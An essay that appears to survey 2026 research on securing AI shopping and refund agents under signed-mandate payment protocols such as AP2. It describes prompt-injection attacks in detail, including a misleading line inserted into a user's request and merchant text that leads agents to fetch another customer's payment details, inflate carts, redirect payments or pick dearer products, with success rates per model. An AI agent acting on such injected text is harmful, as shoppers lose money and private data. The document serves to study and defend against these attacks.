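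Qwen3-8B made so many mistakes on its own that the checks had a lot to catch. Two better models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, each did 36 tasks. Without interference, they made one and three unsafe decisions respectively with the fixed format. With signed rules they made four and six, because the code enforced rules that the first agent had written down wrongly. These numbers are too small to prove that signing made things worse, but there is no sign that it helped. When messages were altered in transit, signing helped as much as before. The two models made unsafe decisions in 83.3% and 100% of runs with the fixed format, and in none with signed rules.

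### Code or a model as the checker

In the runs with signed rules, a language model also judged the decisions that the code was checking, but its verdicts were not used. Under the two attacks that used false tool results or notes, 61 of the merging agent's first decisions broke an original requirement. The code caught 48 of them (78.7%) and the model caught 36 (59.0%). In a sample of 28 correct decisions, the model's false-alarm rate was 43 percentage points higher than the code's.

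Code can't misapply a rule, so its 13 misses must have come from rules that were missing or wrong. The model used the same list, so those errors affected it too, and it added its own. The comparison put the model at a slight disadvantage because it was given only the list and the decision. With the original request, a model might detect that the list had left something out, which code can't do. The researchers also tried only one prompt for the checker. The two better models made too few bad decisions for a useful comparison.

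In separate runs, the model checker could block decisions. Unsafe decisions under attack then averaged 29%, compared with 9% for signed rules. The checker also increased the number of tokens by about half. With gpt-oss-20b, the checker gave no protection against alteration in transit because it also read the altered requirement.

### What a perfect list would change

To see how much of the remaining risk came from extraction, the researchers replaced the model's list with a correct one. Unsafe decisions fell to zero under all five conditions, and correct decisions with no interference rose from 43.8% to 60.4%. The zero was almost guaranteed, because the code now enforced exactly the requirements the researchers used for scoring. Still, it confirms that every unsafe decision that got past the signed rules on Qwen3-8B came from the model's list.

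Qwen3-8B's most common mistake was to record preferences as mandatory. In the runs with no interference, 54 of the 139 items that survived the code's filter had this error. Their quotations were all genuine. Matching a quotation shows that a sentence appears in the request, but the model can still misread that sentence when it writes the accompanying rule. Only 80.9% of the model's lists correctly recorded the requirement that the task was designed to test.

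### Corrupting the request before anyone signs

An attacker can cause such errors deliberately. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers added one misleading line to the request before the first agent read it. Depending on the task, they used the line to withdraw a requirement, rewrite it or tell the agent to leave it out. The rest of the system worked as before.

| Model | Signed rules, original request | Signed rules, corrupted request | Fixed format, corrupted request |
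|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 79.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 72.2% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 97.2% |

With signed rules, the three models made 76 unsafe decisions on corrupted requests. In every case, the list was already wrong when the code signed it, and the signature was valid. The test for genuine quotations didn't help because the misleading line was now part of the text the agent had received.

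Being better at the task did not protect a model. gpt-oss-20b, the most reliable model with the fixed format, produced a wrong list every time, while Qwen3-8B did so in 62.5% of cases. Unsafe decisions by GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, rose from one to nine in 12 tasks. None of these models is close to the best current ones, which might ignore such a line more often.

*Signed but Not Safe* also tests a remedy, a set of checks that code runs after extraction and before signing. The most effective check searches the user's own text for words such as "must" and blocks signing if a sentence containing one has no matching rule. The checks would have stopped all 76 unsafe decisions in the recorded runs.

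The checks would also have refused 45.8% of harmless requests for Qwen3-8B, 11.1% for gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% for gemma-4-12b. Most of these refusals would have done little harm. Without the checks, 16 of the 34 refused requests would have ended in an unsafe decision, 13 would have ended in no decision, and five would have ended well.

The perfect score against the attack is limited evidence that the checks work, because the researchers took some of the words the checks look for from the misleading lines themselves and didn't test lines with other wording. An attacker who knows about the checks would presumably choose different words.

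### How accurately can models write rules?

The requests in that experiment were short and artificial, with one requirement per sentence. Two studies from November 2026 tested extraction on real documents, which are messier, and their results at first seem to conflict.

Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, had pairs of models turn the numerical limits in the entry criteria of 96 clinical trials into formal conditions. One model wrote a specification, the other wrote a program, and a proof checker tested whether the program met the specification. When the same small model did both jobs, the two versions agreed for 59.3% of the documents. The versions from the strongest pair, GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini, agreed for 34.4% and directly contradicted each other for 42.7%.

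These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because some of the disagreement came from the instructions. Maji told the first model to stick to the wording and the second to infer limits that the text only implied. Agreement can also be misleading. In an earlier version, the check succeeded at the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents, but both models had started from the same list of facts, which left them no chance to disagree.

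Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, had much better results. Their system converts sentences about who may see or change which records into formal access rules. A language model fills in a fixed template, and code turns the template into rules. The rules matched the meaning of 95.7% of the 714 sentences, and the other 31 sentences produced rules with errors.

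They then had a model translate each rule back into English and used another model call to compare the translation with the original sentence. Together with a few simple tests in code, these steps sent 10.5% of the sentences to a person and caught 26 of the 31 errors. If the reviewers corrected every error they received, five would remain in 714 sentences. In earlier work by the same group, tests of structure alone caught only 9.2% of the errors that the researchers had deliberately introduced, because a rule that gives access to a patient's whole record is as well formed as one that gives access only to her identification number.

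The two studies are easier to reconcile than they look. Maji counted whole documents and Habib and colleagues counted sentences. If a document contains ten rules, each with a 95.7% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.957¹⁰ ≈ 0.64

A shopper with three simple requirements can expect better results than that, but a company converting a long policy should expect some errors and plan for a person to review the converted policy.

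Neither study included an attacker. Translating a rule back into English shows whether it matches the source text, so a rule that accurately records a sentence planted by an attacker would pass this check. A user who reads the rules can catch such a rule because she knows what she wanted.

### Misleading text from merchants

A shopping agent has to read product descriptions written by merchants. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested how dishonest descriptions can affect AP2's sample agent for purchases the user approves in person. They left the agent's code unchanged and added three kinds of text.

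| Attack | What the text tries to do | Success | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Make the agent fetch another customer's payment details | 90% of 50 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Cart | Add an item, raise a price or redirect the payment | 56% of 50 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Choice | Steer the agent to a dearer product with a false factual claim | 73.3% of 90 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |

These rates can't be used to rank the attacks, because the choice attack ran on a newer model. On the older one, it succeeded 23.3% of the time. The lookup and cart attacks also reached these rates only after three rounds of rewording, with the lookup attack starting at 32%. Louck and colleagues counted the choice attack as successful when the agent recommended the more expensive product, but an attentive shopper could still reject the recommendation.

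The choice attack worked on all 17 Google models tested, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%, and on GPT-5.5 41.1% of the time. It worked in 1.2% of trials on Claude Opus 5, which tended to check the claim with the merchant or suggest another product. So a model can learn to resist the attack, but neither price nor general ability predicted which models would. Google's consumer assistant rejected one such claim all eight times when the user pasted it into the chat, but accepted it all 12 times when it came from a web page the assistant had fetched.

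### A defense that checks the record

Louck and colleagues built a defense that doesn't depend on recognizing suspicious text. To stop the lookup attack, it prevents the agent from specifying an account name. The agent can request only the payment details for the current login session, and it receives a token that works once, for one merchant and one cart.

To stop the cart attack, the software records each listing when the agent sees it and compares the signed cart with that record. Suppose line i of the cart has price p_i and quantity q_i, the displayed price was d_i, and the user's request allows a quantity of at most r_i. The cart passes if the merchant displayed every product in it and

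p_i = d_i and q_i ≤ r_i for every i, and total = Σ_i p_i q_i

The payment must also go to the merchant that displayed the product, and extra charges such as shipping must be listed on separate lines. In the tests, these checks blocked both attacks and rejected no honest purchases. Rewording the description can't get around the checks because they don't use it. The researchers also added a text scanner as a second layer, but rewritten text got past it in 79% of cart attacks and 17% of lookup attacks.

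These checks accepted all 68 carts that resulted from the choice attack, because the carts contained no errors that the checks could detect. Suppose a shop offers red shoes at $80 and $140, and its description falsely implies that the cheaper pair is no longer available. The agent buys the $140 pair. The merchant did display that pair, the price matches, the total is right and the money goes to the right shop.

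If the cheaper pair really had sold out, the signed record would be the same and the purchase would be what the shopper wanted. So no check of the record alone can block the bad purchase without also blocking the good one. The attack doesn't clearly violate judgment integrity, the condition that irrelevant content should not change a decision, because whether a product is in stock is relevant.

The best remaining clue is the price. If the user has set no budget and the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest one that fits her request, the defense asks her to confirm. It flagged all 68 carts, which was inevitable because the attack always promoted a more expensive product. The researchers also tried 24 honest requests for which the more expensive product was the right one. The defense asked for confirmation in all 16 that had no budget and in none of the eight that had one.

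Louck and colleagues conclude that stating a budget removes the unnecessary questions and leaves the protection intact. That seems too optimistic, because a shopper who sets a $150 limit would not be asked before her agent buys the $140 shoes instead of the $80 ones.

### Inputs before the mandate

The budget itself can be wrong, as well as the purchases made within it. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analyzes version 0.2 of AP2 across five ways of deploying it and lists 48 threats. AP2 protects mandates and receipts after signing, but it doesn't protect the product data, tool results and messages between agents that the agent uses to write the mandate.

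They rated eight threats as high in at least one kind of deployment. Two of these concern what the agent reads or receives from tools while it prepares a mandate. Another concerns fraud-risk data, which the shopping agent in AP2's sample code attaches without a signature. This data can influence whether a payment needs an extra identity check. One of the lower-rated threats is that an agent fills in missing constraints itself instead of asking the user.

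The ratings combine a standard severity score with a score for features such as autonomy and tool use. Eight outside raters gave the same severity level in 111 of 120 ratings, so the method is fairly consistent, but it doesn't estimate how often the threats occur. No complete public deployment of AP2 existed, so Aviv and colleagues built their own and demonstrated the eight threats on it under conditions they chose.

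In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera that costs no more than $50. A merchant's catalog and price tool suggest that the purchase might need a higher limit. A part of the shopping agent is supposed to object, but an earlier change to its prompt has made it too lenient. The agent drafts a mandate that allows up to $80 and doesn't restrict who may receive the money. The approval screen presents this as room for extra costs at checkout, and the user accepts. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera. Every signature is valid, and the payment passes the amount check because it is within the mandate's $80 limit.

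AP2 relies on the user's approval to catch extraction errors. Here that check fails even if the screen hides nothing, because the user trusts an explanation that came from the merchant. Aviv and colleagues recommend that code outside the model decide when to ask the user, and that the approval screen show the exact maximum, point out any missing restriction on payees, and reject a maximum above the user's limit. This last check requires the screen to get the $50 limit from somewhere other than the agent, such as a box where the user types it. That constraint would then come directly from the user and would not need to be extracted.

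### Does AP2 at least limit the losses?

AP2's designers could reply that most of these experiments test for something they never promised. They never expected to prevent prompt injection, and AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* claims only that, with constraints enforced, "the worst-case financial and logical impacts are strictly bounded". On this view, the failure that matters is emptying the shopper's account, and buying the $140 shoes is tolerable.

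The reply is sound if the constraints are there and are right. If M is the signed mandate, the largest possible loss from one purchase is

max { loss(a) : a is in Permitted(M) }

where Permitted(M) is the set of actions that satisfy every constraint. A mandate with no constraints permits everything, so the limit disappears. The sample agent that Louck and colleagues attacked creates mandates with no constraints at all, and AP2's own software tests confirm that an empty list produces no violations.

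This matters less because that agent handles purchases the user approves in person, so she can see the amount before she pays. The limit then depends on how carefully she checks. AP2's other sample agent, which handles purchases in her absence, does fill in a list of permitted payees and a range of amounts.

Filled-in constraints work well for what they cover. Louck and colleagues applied those two types to the results of further attacks on 27 models. The list of payees stopped all 634 redirected payments, and a maximum equal to the requested price stopped all 534 inflated ones. The constraints stopped none of the 597 carts with an unwanted extra item, because the total hadn't changed. When the attack promoted a more expensive product, only a tight maximum stopped it. The researchers ran the constraint checks on recorded outcomes and didn't attack the second sample agent directly.

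When somebody fills in the constraints badly, as in the camera purchase, AP2 still limits the loss, but to $80 instead of $50, and the money can go to anyone. A user who signs the $80 limit has less protection than she thinks, though far more than she would have with no limit.

The argument does not cover the lookup attack, because the agent asks for payment details before any cart or mandate exists and no constraint can apply to the request. Google accepted the report of this flaw as a moderate-severity bug.

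A limit on one purchase also gives little protection if somebody can use the same mandate repeatedly. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, address this with a program that checks each mandate when an agent uses it. The program compares a hash of the task, agent, merchant and permitted scope with one in the mandate, and accepts each mandate's one-time number only once. In simulations it stopped every attempt to reuse or redirect a mandate, and each check took about 3.8 milliseconds. A simpler verifier that tested only signatures and expiry dates stopped none. The researchers, who work at eBay, did this before version 0.2 of AP2 added its own defenses against reuse. Their program confirms only that an agent is using a valid mandate once and in the right place, so it would let the $80 camera purchase through the first time.

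## What semantic integrity could mean in practice

A vendor could advertise "semantic integrity" for an ordinary signature check, for AP2's constraints or for a well-trained model, and buyers couldn't tell from the term how much protection they were getting. The term could mean at least five things, which the table lists from the weakest claim about the model's behavior to the strongest.

| Definition | What someone signs | Who checks | Evidence needed | What can still fail |
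|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged bytes: the message is the one the operator signed | The message | Any verifier | A valid signature and proof of whose key it is | Everything after the check |
| Verified input: the model received exactly what the verifier accepted | The message and a record of the model's input | Software in front of the model, or an outsider | A matching digest from a source the checker trusts | The model's reading of the input |
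| Satisfied constraints: the action obeys signed rules | The constraints | A program guarding the tool | The proposed action and any running totals | Missing or mistaken constraints |
| Bounded variation: behavior changes by at most a stated amount across a defined set of wordings and contexts | The instruction and a test report | A tester | Many trials on cases drawn from the set | Cases outside the set, and consistent mistakes |
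| Endorsement: the action is what the signer would approve | The action itself, or a later review of it | The signer or an adjudicator | Her informed judgment | She can be absent, misled or undecided |

A system can meet a stronger definition without meeting the weaker ones. A shopper may be delighted with a $152 pair of shoes that exceeded her $150 limit, and a model may do what a shop manager wanted even after somebody has altered the manager's sentence.

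### Evidence of what the model received and produced

A shop that runs its own model can confirm in code that the model receives the verified text. If another company runs the model, the shop needs evidence from outside its own computers.

A provider could sign a record of each exchange. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes that the provider sign a digest of the customer's request together with a digest of the response. When a response arrives in pieces, the digests form a chain, so the customer can detect a missing, altered or reordered piece. An intermediary allowed to change the request signs a receipt for the change. Guan states that these signatures and receipts don't show which model the provider ran, whether it added a hidden prompt, or whether the answer is true. A dishonest provider can also sign a false record.

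Signed outputs work better against a dishonest relay between the customer and an honest provider. *Rewriting the Response Path* (May 2026) presents a version called sign-c, which signs the tool calls in a standard form because honest relays often reorder fields, and that would break a signature on the whole response. The customer's software is set up in advance to expect a signature, so it also rejects responses if the relay has removed the signature. In tests, sign-c rejected all 411 altered programming answers and accepted all 694 genuine responses in a separate benchmark, adding about three milliseconds per call. Without it, the alterations were hard to notice. On one set of programming problems, 99.7% of the altered solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakness the relay had introduced. But the provider's gateway makes the signature, so the customer still has to trust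 everything between the gateway and the model.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that such a receipt comes from the very company that the customer suspects of cheating. One alternative is attested computation, in which a chip runs the model in an isolated area that the rest of the computer can't read or change. The chip signs a digest of the program it has loaded:

σ = Sign(sk_chip, H(code), nonce)

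Here sk_chip is a key locked inside the chip, and the nonce is a fresh random number from the person checking, which prevents anyone from reusing an old attestation. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) extends the method so that several parties who don't trust the server can verify what a model did with their data and questions. These parties must all trust the chip's manufacturer instead. The paper's threat model excludes side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing.

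The hardware is already available, but customers of large model services mostly can't use it this way. *Beyond Training* reports that Google and Amazon both rent out isolated computing, but neither offers it through its main service for calling models. It predicts regulators could require this within two or three years.

Song's own proposal replaces the trusted chip with a mathematical proof. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes its model, hidden prompts and sampling rule without revealing them. For each response, it can then prove that it has a record of a computation that matches the commitment and produced that response from the user's request. Checking the proof takes only an ordinary computer and doesn't reveal the model's weights. Generating proofs is still slow. One for Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, took 450 seconds on a graphics processor.

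The proof tests random samples of the computation, so it tolerates some deviation. It is designed to catch a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. Lowering the limits from 50% to 10% would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the proving work by about 6.6. Even then, a provider could change the one token that turns a $30 refund into $100, and Song lists small changes to the output among the things the method doesn't protect against.

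All of this evidence concerns where an output came from. If the model mistakes a dented box for a broken kettle, a perfect attestation proves that this model made the mistake. That can still be valuable, because the manager then knows to fix the instruction or change the model rather than look for a thief.

### Blocking listed actions

Signed constraints restrict actions, and code can enforce those restrictions exactly. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) describes a monitor that inspects every action before it happens and can stop it. Given a list of forbidden actions, the monitor can block exactly those actions without predicting what the model will do.

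This works for "pay more than $100" but not for "promise something the company can't deliver", because sending an email is an ordinary action and the monitor would have to judge what the email says. Code will also enforce a constraint that a model extracted wrongly, as in *Signed but Not Safe*.

### Limiting how much behavior varies

No constraint captures the word "damaged", but the shop can at least require the model to treat equivalent cases alike. Let P_M(· | w, c) be the probabilities that model M gives to each possible action after reading wording w in context c. Let m be the wording the manager signed and c₀ the context for one particular complaint. Bounded variation then requires

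d( P_M(· | w, c), P_M(· | m, c₀) ) ≤ ε for every pair (w, c) in S

where S is a set of wordings and contexts that ought to lead to the same behavior, d measures the distance between two sets of probabilities, and ε is the largest distance allowed. A common choice for d is the total variation distance:

d(P, Q) = ½ Σ_a | P(a) − Q(a) |

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any group of actions. If ε is 0.05, for example, changing the wording can raise or lower the chance of a $100 refund by at most five percentage points. Judgment integrity, as Qu and colleagues define it, is the case where ε is zero and the only thing that varies is irrelevant material added to what the agent reads.

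A claim of this kind means little unless it specifies S, d and M. To choose S, somebody has to decide which differences between contexts shouldn't matter. S can't include every complaint, because the model should treat a smashed kettle and an intact one differently. It might include the same complaint with its documents in another order, or with "the packaging had a dent" in place of "the box was dented".

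The wordings need the same care, since "all paraphrases of the manager's sentence" isn't a definite set. One rewording might replace "damaged items" with "defective items", and a rewording of that might say "unsatisfactory items". Each step looks small, but the last version would cover a working kettle in the wrong color. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) assumes for its main guarantee that rewording a paraphrase gives the same range of results as rewording the original, but acknowledges that its own software may violate this assumption. A tester should therefore name the starting sentence as well as the method of rewording it.

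The choice of distance matters because total variation doesn't measure how bad a change is. Suppose the model always refunds $30 for a broken mug when it reads the signed wording. With one rewording it pays $31 in 5% of runs, and with another it pays $100 in 5% of runs. The total variation distance is 0.05 both times, but the average refund rises by five cents in the first case and by $3.50 in the second. For payments, a limit on the change in dollars may be more useful.

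In Guo's test of paper reviews, results differed far more between versions of Claude Opus than between instructions. A bound measured on one version is no evidence about the next.

Like judgment integrity, bounded variation covers only consistency, so the shop also needs evidence that the model handles the signed wording well.

### What 300 rewordings can show

Nobody can try every member of a large set, but a tester can draw members at random. The claim then becomes slightly weaker:

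Pr over (w, c) drawn from D [ distance is greater than ε ] ≤ δ

D is the method used to draw the cases, such as giving a particular model a fixed prompt for writing paraphrases. The new number δ caps how often a case can break the limit, because a random sample can't rule out rare exceptions.

Suppose the tester draws 300 rewordings independently and finds no violation. If the true violation rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

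p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994

The tester can state with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of rewordings drawn this way violate the limit, because at any higher rate a clean result would have a less than 5% chance. To lower the bound to 0.1%, she would need about 3,000 clean draws.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* that a tester may recalculate this bound after every draw and stop whenever she likes. Their version gives no guarantee after even one violation. The older Clopper–Pearson interval, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to harmful outputs, still gives a bound after a violation if the tester fixed the number of draws in advance. With one violation in 300 draws, the upper bound is about 1.6%. However, she can't rewrite the instruction after a failure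 and keep counting the earlier clean results.

She must also be able to recognize a violation. Wang and colleagues read the model's probabilities directly, so they can calculate a score for each rewording. A shop that sees only one refund per run can't measure a distance this way, but it could count a violation whenever the refund differs from the one the manager approved. The 1% would then cover the chances of drawing a bad wording and of an unlucky run combined.

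The result may not hold for rewordings drawn from a different distribution. Wang and colleagues show that if the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is r, the bound on the violation rate rises by r. With r = 0.05, the shop's bound would go from 1% to 6%. The test doesn't measure r, so somebody has to justify its value separately.

An adversary makes r as large as possible. Suppose the paraphrasing software produces one harmful wording in every 1,000 draws. A test with 300 draws has a 74% chance of missing that wording, but an attacker who knows it can use it every time. The distance between his distribution of wordings and the tester's is then 0.999, which leaves no useful bound. A signature stops him from rewording the manager's instruction, but he can still choose the wording of his own complaint, which is part of the context.

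Amer and colleagues put a price on this. If a fraction α of uses come from an attacker, who succeeds with probability σ and causes a loss of at least λ each time, the expected loss per use is at least

α × σ × λ

whatever the average error in ordinary use. If one complaint in 100 comes from an attacker who gets an undeserved $100 half the time, the shop loses at least 50 cents per complaint. A test by people who are trying to break the system gives better evidence about σ than any number of random paraphrases, though it still can't cover attackers who are cleverer than the testers.

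### Why undecidability is not the main obstacle

Some researchers doubt that anyone could verify a model's behavior even in principle. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behavior has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none. Melo, Máximo and colleagues applied the theorem to whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). They proposed that developers build systems from proven parts and guarantee that those systems always halt.

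Amer and colleagues prove a related result for filters on a model's output. If the model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists only when an algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. If no such algorithm exists, every filter misclassifies infinitely many texts.

Neither result settles what a shop can know about its own model, because the shop wants to check one model with fixed limits on the length of its input and output. Such a model has finitely many possible inputs and outputs, so a sufficiently large computer could work through all of them and calculate every distance in the formula above. Amer and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect filter always exists when outputs have a maximum length. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) notes that exhaustive search can decide such questions for programs with limited time and memory.

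Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts this for a single fixed system but thinks it helps very little, because the search can be hopelessly long and its result may not apply once the system changes itself. The first point is clearly right, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. But the calculation for 300 rewordings doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, so the shop can get a useful statistical bound without a complete search. The second point matters for a system that rewrites itself without supervision, but a shop that installs new versions one at a time can test each one before using it.

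Even with unlimited computing power, the shop would still face its hardest problem, deciding which refunds are right. A complete list of what the model does with every possible complaint wouldn't settle that without a specification. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) suggests a "semantic contract" that states the acceptance criteria, the forbidden interpretations and how much ambiguity the user will tolerate. Without one, the paper warns, a system can solve a plausible problem that nobody authorized it to solve. The manager might specify that a dent in the packaging isn't damage and that a customer's own account is enough evidence for refunds under $40. Such a contract can settle more cases than her ten words, but two sensible managers might write different contracts for reasons that no theorem about computation explains.

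The shop also has to choose cases that resemble the ones it will meet. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing such sets of cases, so that other people can inspect and change the description. A program in this language draws random prompts and calculates bounds on how often a model behaves as required. In one set of driving scenes, with right turns in the rain, the model Qwen-VL gave a safe response at most 10% of the time, but a different set of roads and weather could have given another number. Old complaints are a good starting point for the shop, but they become less representative when it begins to sell a new kind of product.

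Amer and colleagues recommend expressing rules about meaning as a tolerated error rate for a stated use and adversary, and naming a person to review the mistakes. I think this is the most realistic form of semantic integrity for instructions that code can't check. The manager could sign such a statement along with her instruction, and a tester could later show that a model fails to meet it.

### What the signer would endorse

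An error rate still depends on who decides what counts as an error, and for endorsement that is the signer. The simplest way to learn her view is to ask her before the action. A shopper who looks at the final cart and signs it has endorsed that purchase, so her signature covers the action and not just the instruction that led to it.

The manager can't do this for thousands of refunds, but she could review a random sample afterwards and sign her verdicts. If she reviewed 300 refund decisions from one month and objected to none, the same calculation as before would give an upper bound of about 1% on the share of that month's decisions she would object to. Her review can't recover money already sent to the wrong person, but the shop can use her verdicts to decide whether to keep using the model.

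Her verdict also depends on what she knows and when she is asked. She may approve a refund because the model's summary left out the customer's four earlier claims, or object to one she would have accepted on a less busy day. A definition of endorsement should therefore specify what information she gets and when she answers. The user who accepted an $80 limit for the $50 camera endorsed that mandate, but presumably wouldn't have if she had known the real price.

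### How the law treats signed words

In English and American law, a signature on a written contract is evidence that the signer agreed to its words. It generally binds her even if she didn't read them, with exceptions such as fraud. But the signature doesn't settle what the words mean, so if the parties disagree, a court decides, usually by asking what a reasonable reader in their position would have understood rather than what one of them privately had in mind.

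Courts mostly protect plain meaning, in the sense used for the refund sentence. This is fair to the other party, who can read the words but not the signer's mind. A merchant who receives a shopping mandate is in the same position and has good reason to rely on its wording. But when a manager instructs her own agent, the instruction is meant to express only her wishes, so the agent should give her intent more weight.

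A court also has advantages over a model handling a complaint. It hears both sides, can demand more evidence, and can order compensation if somebody has already acted on the wrong reading. But it is too slow and expensive to decide 10,000 refunds a month. A shop could copy part of the arrangement by letting the model decide ordinary cases and letting customers appeal to the manager. She could then include her decisions in the next instruction she signs.

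A digital signature reveals whether somebody changed the document afterwards, which a handwritten signature does little to show. But it is less closely tied to a person than a handwritten signature is, because hostile software on the signer's computer could use her key without her knowledge.

In a message to a cryptography mailing list titled *Digital signatures have a big problem with meaning*, Wheeler (2005) complained that people treated digital signatures as if they showed that somebody had read, understood and agreed to the content. Wheeler described a scheme from the 1990s in which consumers would pay $100 a year for certificates with a "non-repudiation" setting, which would move the burden of proof in payment disputes from the merchant to the consumer. The signature didn't cover the certificate, so a merchant could have attached a certificate with that setting to a payment whose signer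 had never chosen it.

The same thing could happen to people who use shopping agents. If payment companies treat a signed mandate as proof of what the shopper wanted, she will pay for every mistake her agent made in writing it. A fairer rule would treat the signature as strong evidence of what she signed but weaker evidence of what she wanted, and would let her use other evidence to show that she wanted something else.

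### What AP2's records could give an adjudicator

AP2 describes how to check its records in a dispute but leaves the decision to others. The relevant records are the cart and payment mandates and a receipt for each. An adjudicator's software verifies the mandates again, recalculates the hash of the cart that the merchant signed, and confirms that each receipt belongs to its mandate. According to AP2, the mandates can then serve as evidence of what the user and each company saw.

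Suppose a shopper complains about shoes that her agent bought while she was away.

| Her complaint | What the signed records show | What the adjudicator still needs |
|---|---|---|
| They cost more than her limit | The limit in the mandate and the amount paid | Where the limit came from, if she says it wasn't hers |
| They came from a shop she didn't choose | The permitted shops and the merchant that signed the cart | What the approval screen displayed, if the shop is on the list |
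| They are the wrong size | The product codes in the mandate and in the cart | Her original request, and a look inside the box |
| A cheaper pair was available | The pair the agent bought and its price | The product pages the agent read |

The records make it easy to assign blame for a broken constraint. If the mandate set a $150 limit and the payment company accepted $170, the company's check failed, and the shopper doesn't need to prove anything about her agent. If she received the wrong size, the records can show that the merchant sold exactly what the mandate allowed. The fault then probably lies with the agent, the screen, or a shopper who didn't read the screen carefully.

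The mandate contains the data given to the approval screen, but the screen might not have shown the shopper all of it, so "saw" is slightly too strong. A signed copy of the screen's contents would be better evidence. The adjudicator also has to obtain the records. AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep them, and it has no automated way to request the cart mandate from the agent or the merchant. To protect the shopper's privacy, the agent shows each company only the parts of an open mandate it needs, so it's possible that no single company has all of it.

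Some of the most useful evidence never enters AP2's records. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The resort's page gives a nightly rate and says that it includes a mandatory charge, but doesn't mention tax. If the agent books and the final bill is too high, its owner would have to rely on the agent's own record of the page's terms, even though the agent's conduct is in question, because no other record exists.

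The problem seems to be common. In an automated survey of 330 online merchants, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues could determine the full price, including all charges, at only 18. Better access might have raised that count, since they couldn't collect enough evidence to rank about two-thirds of the merchants. They grade evidence by whether it comes from an agent's own record, an offer the merchant signed, an independent witness or a payment processor.

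A signed offer would help with the complaint about the cheaper shoes. If the merchant had signed the product page when the agent read it, and the page said the $80 pair had sold out, the adjudicator could compare that statement with the merchant's stock records for the same hour.
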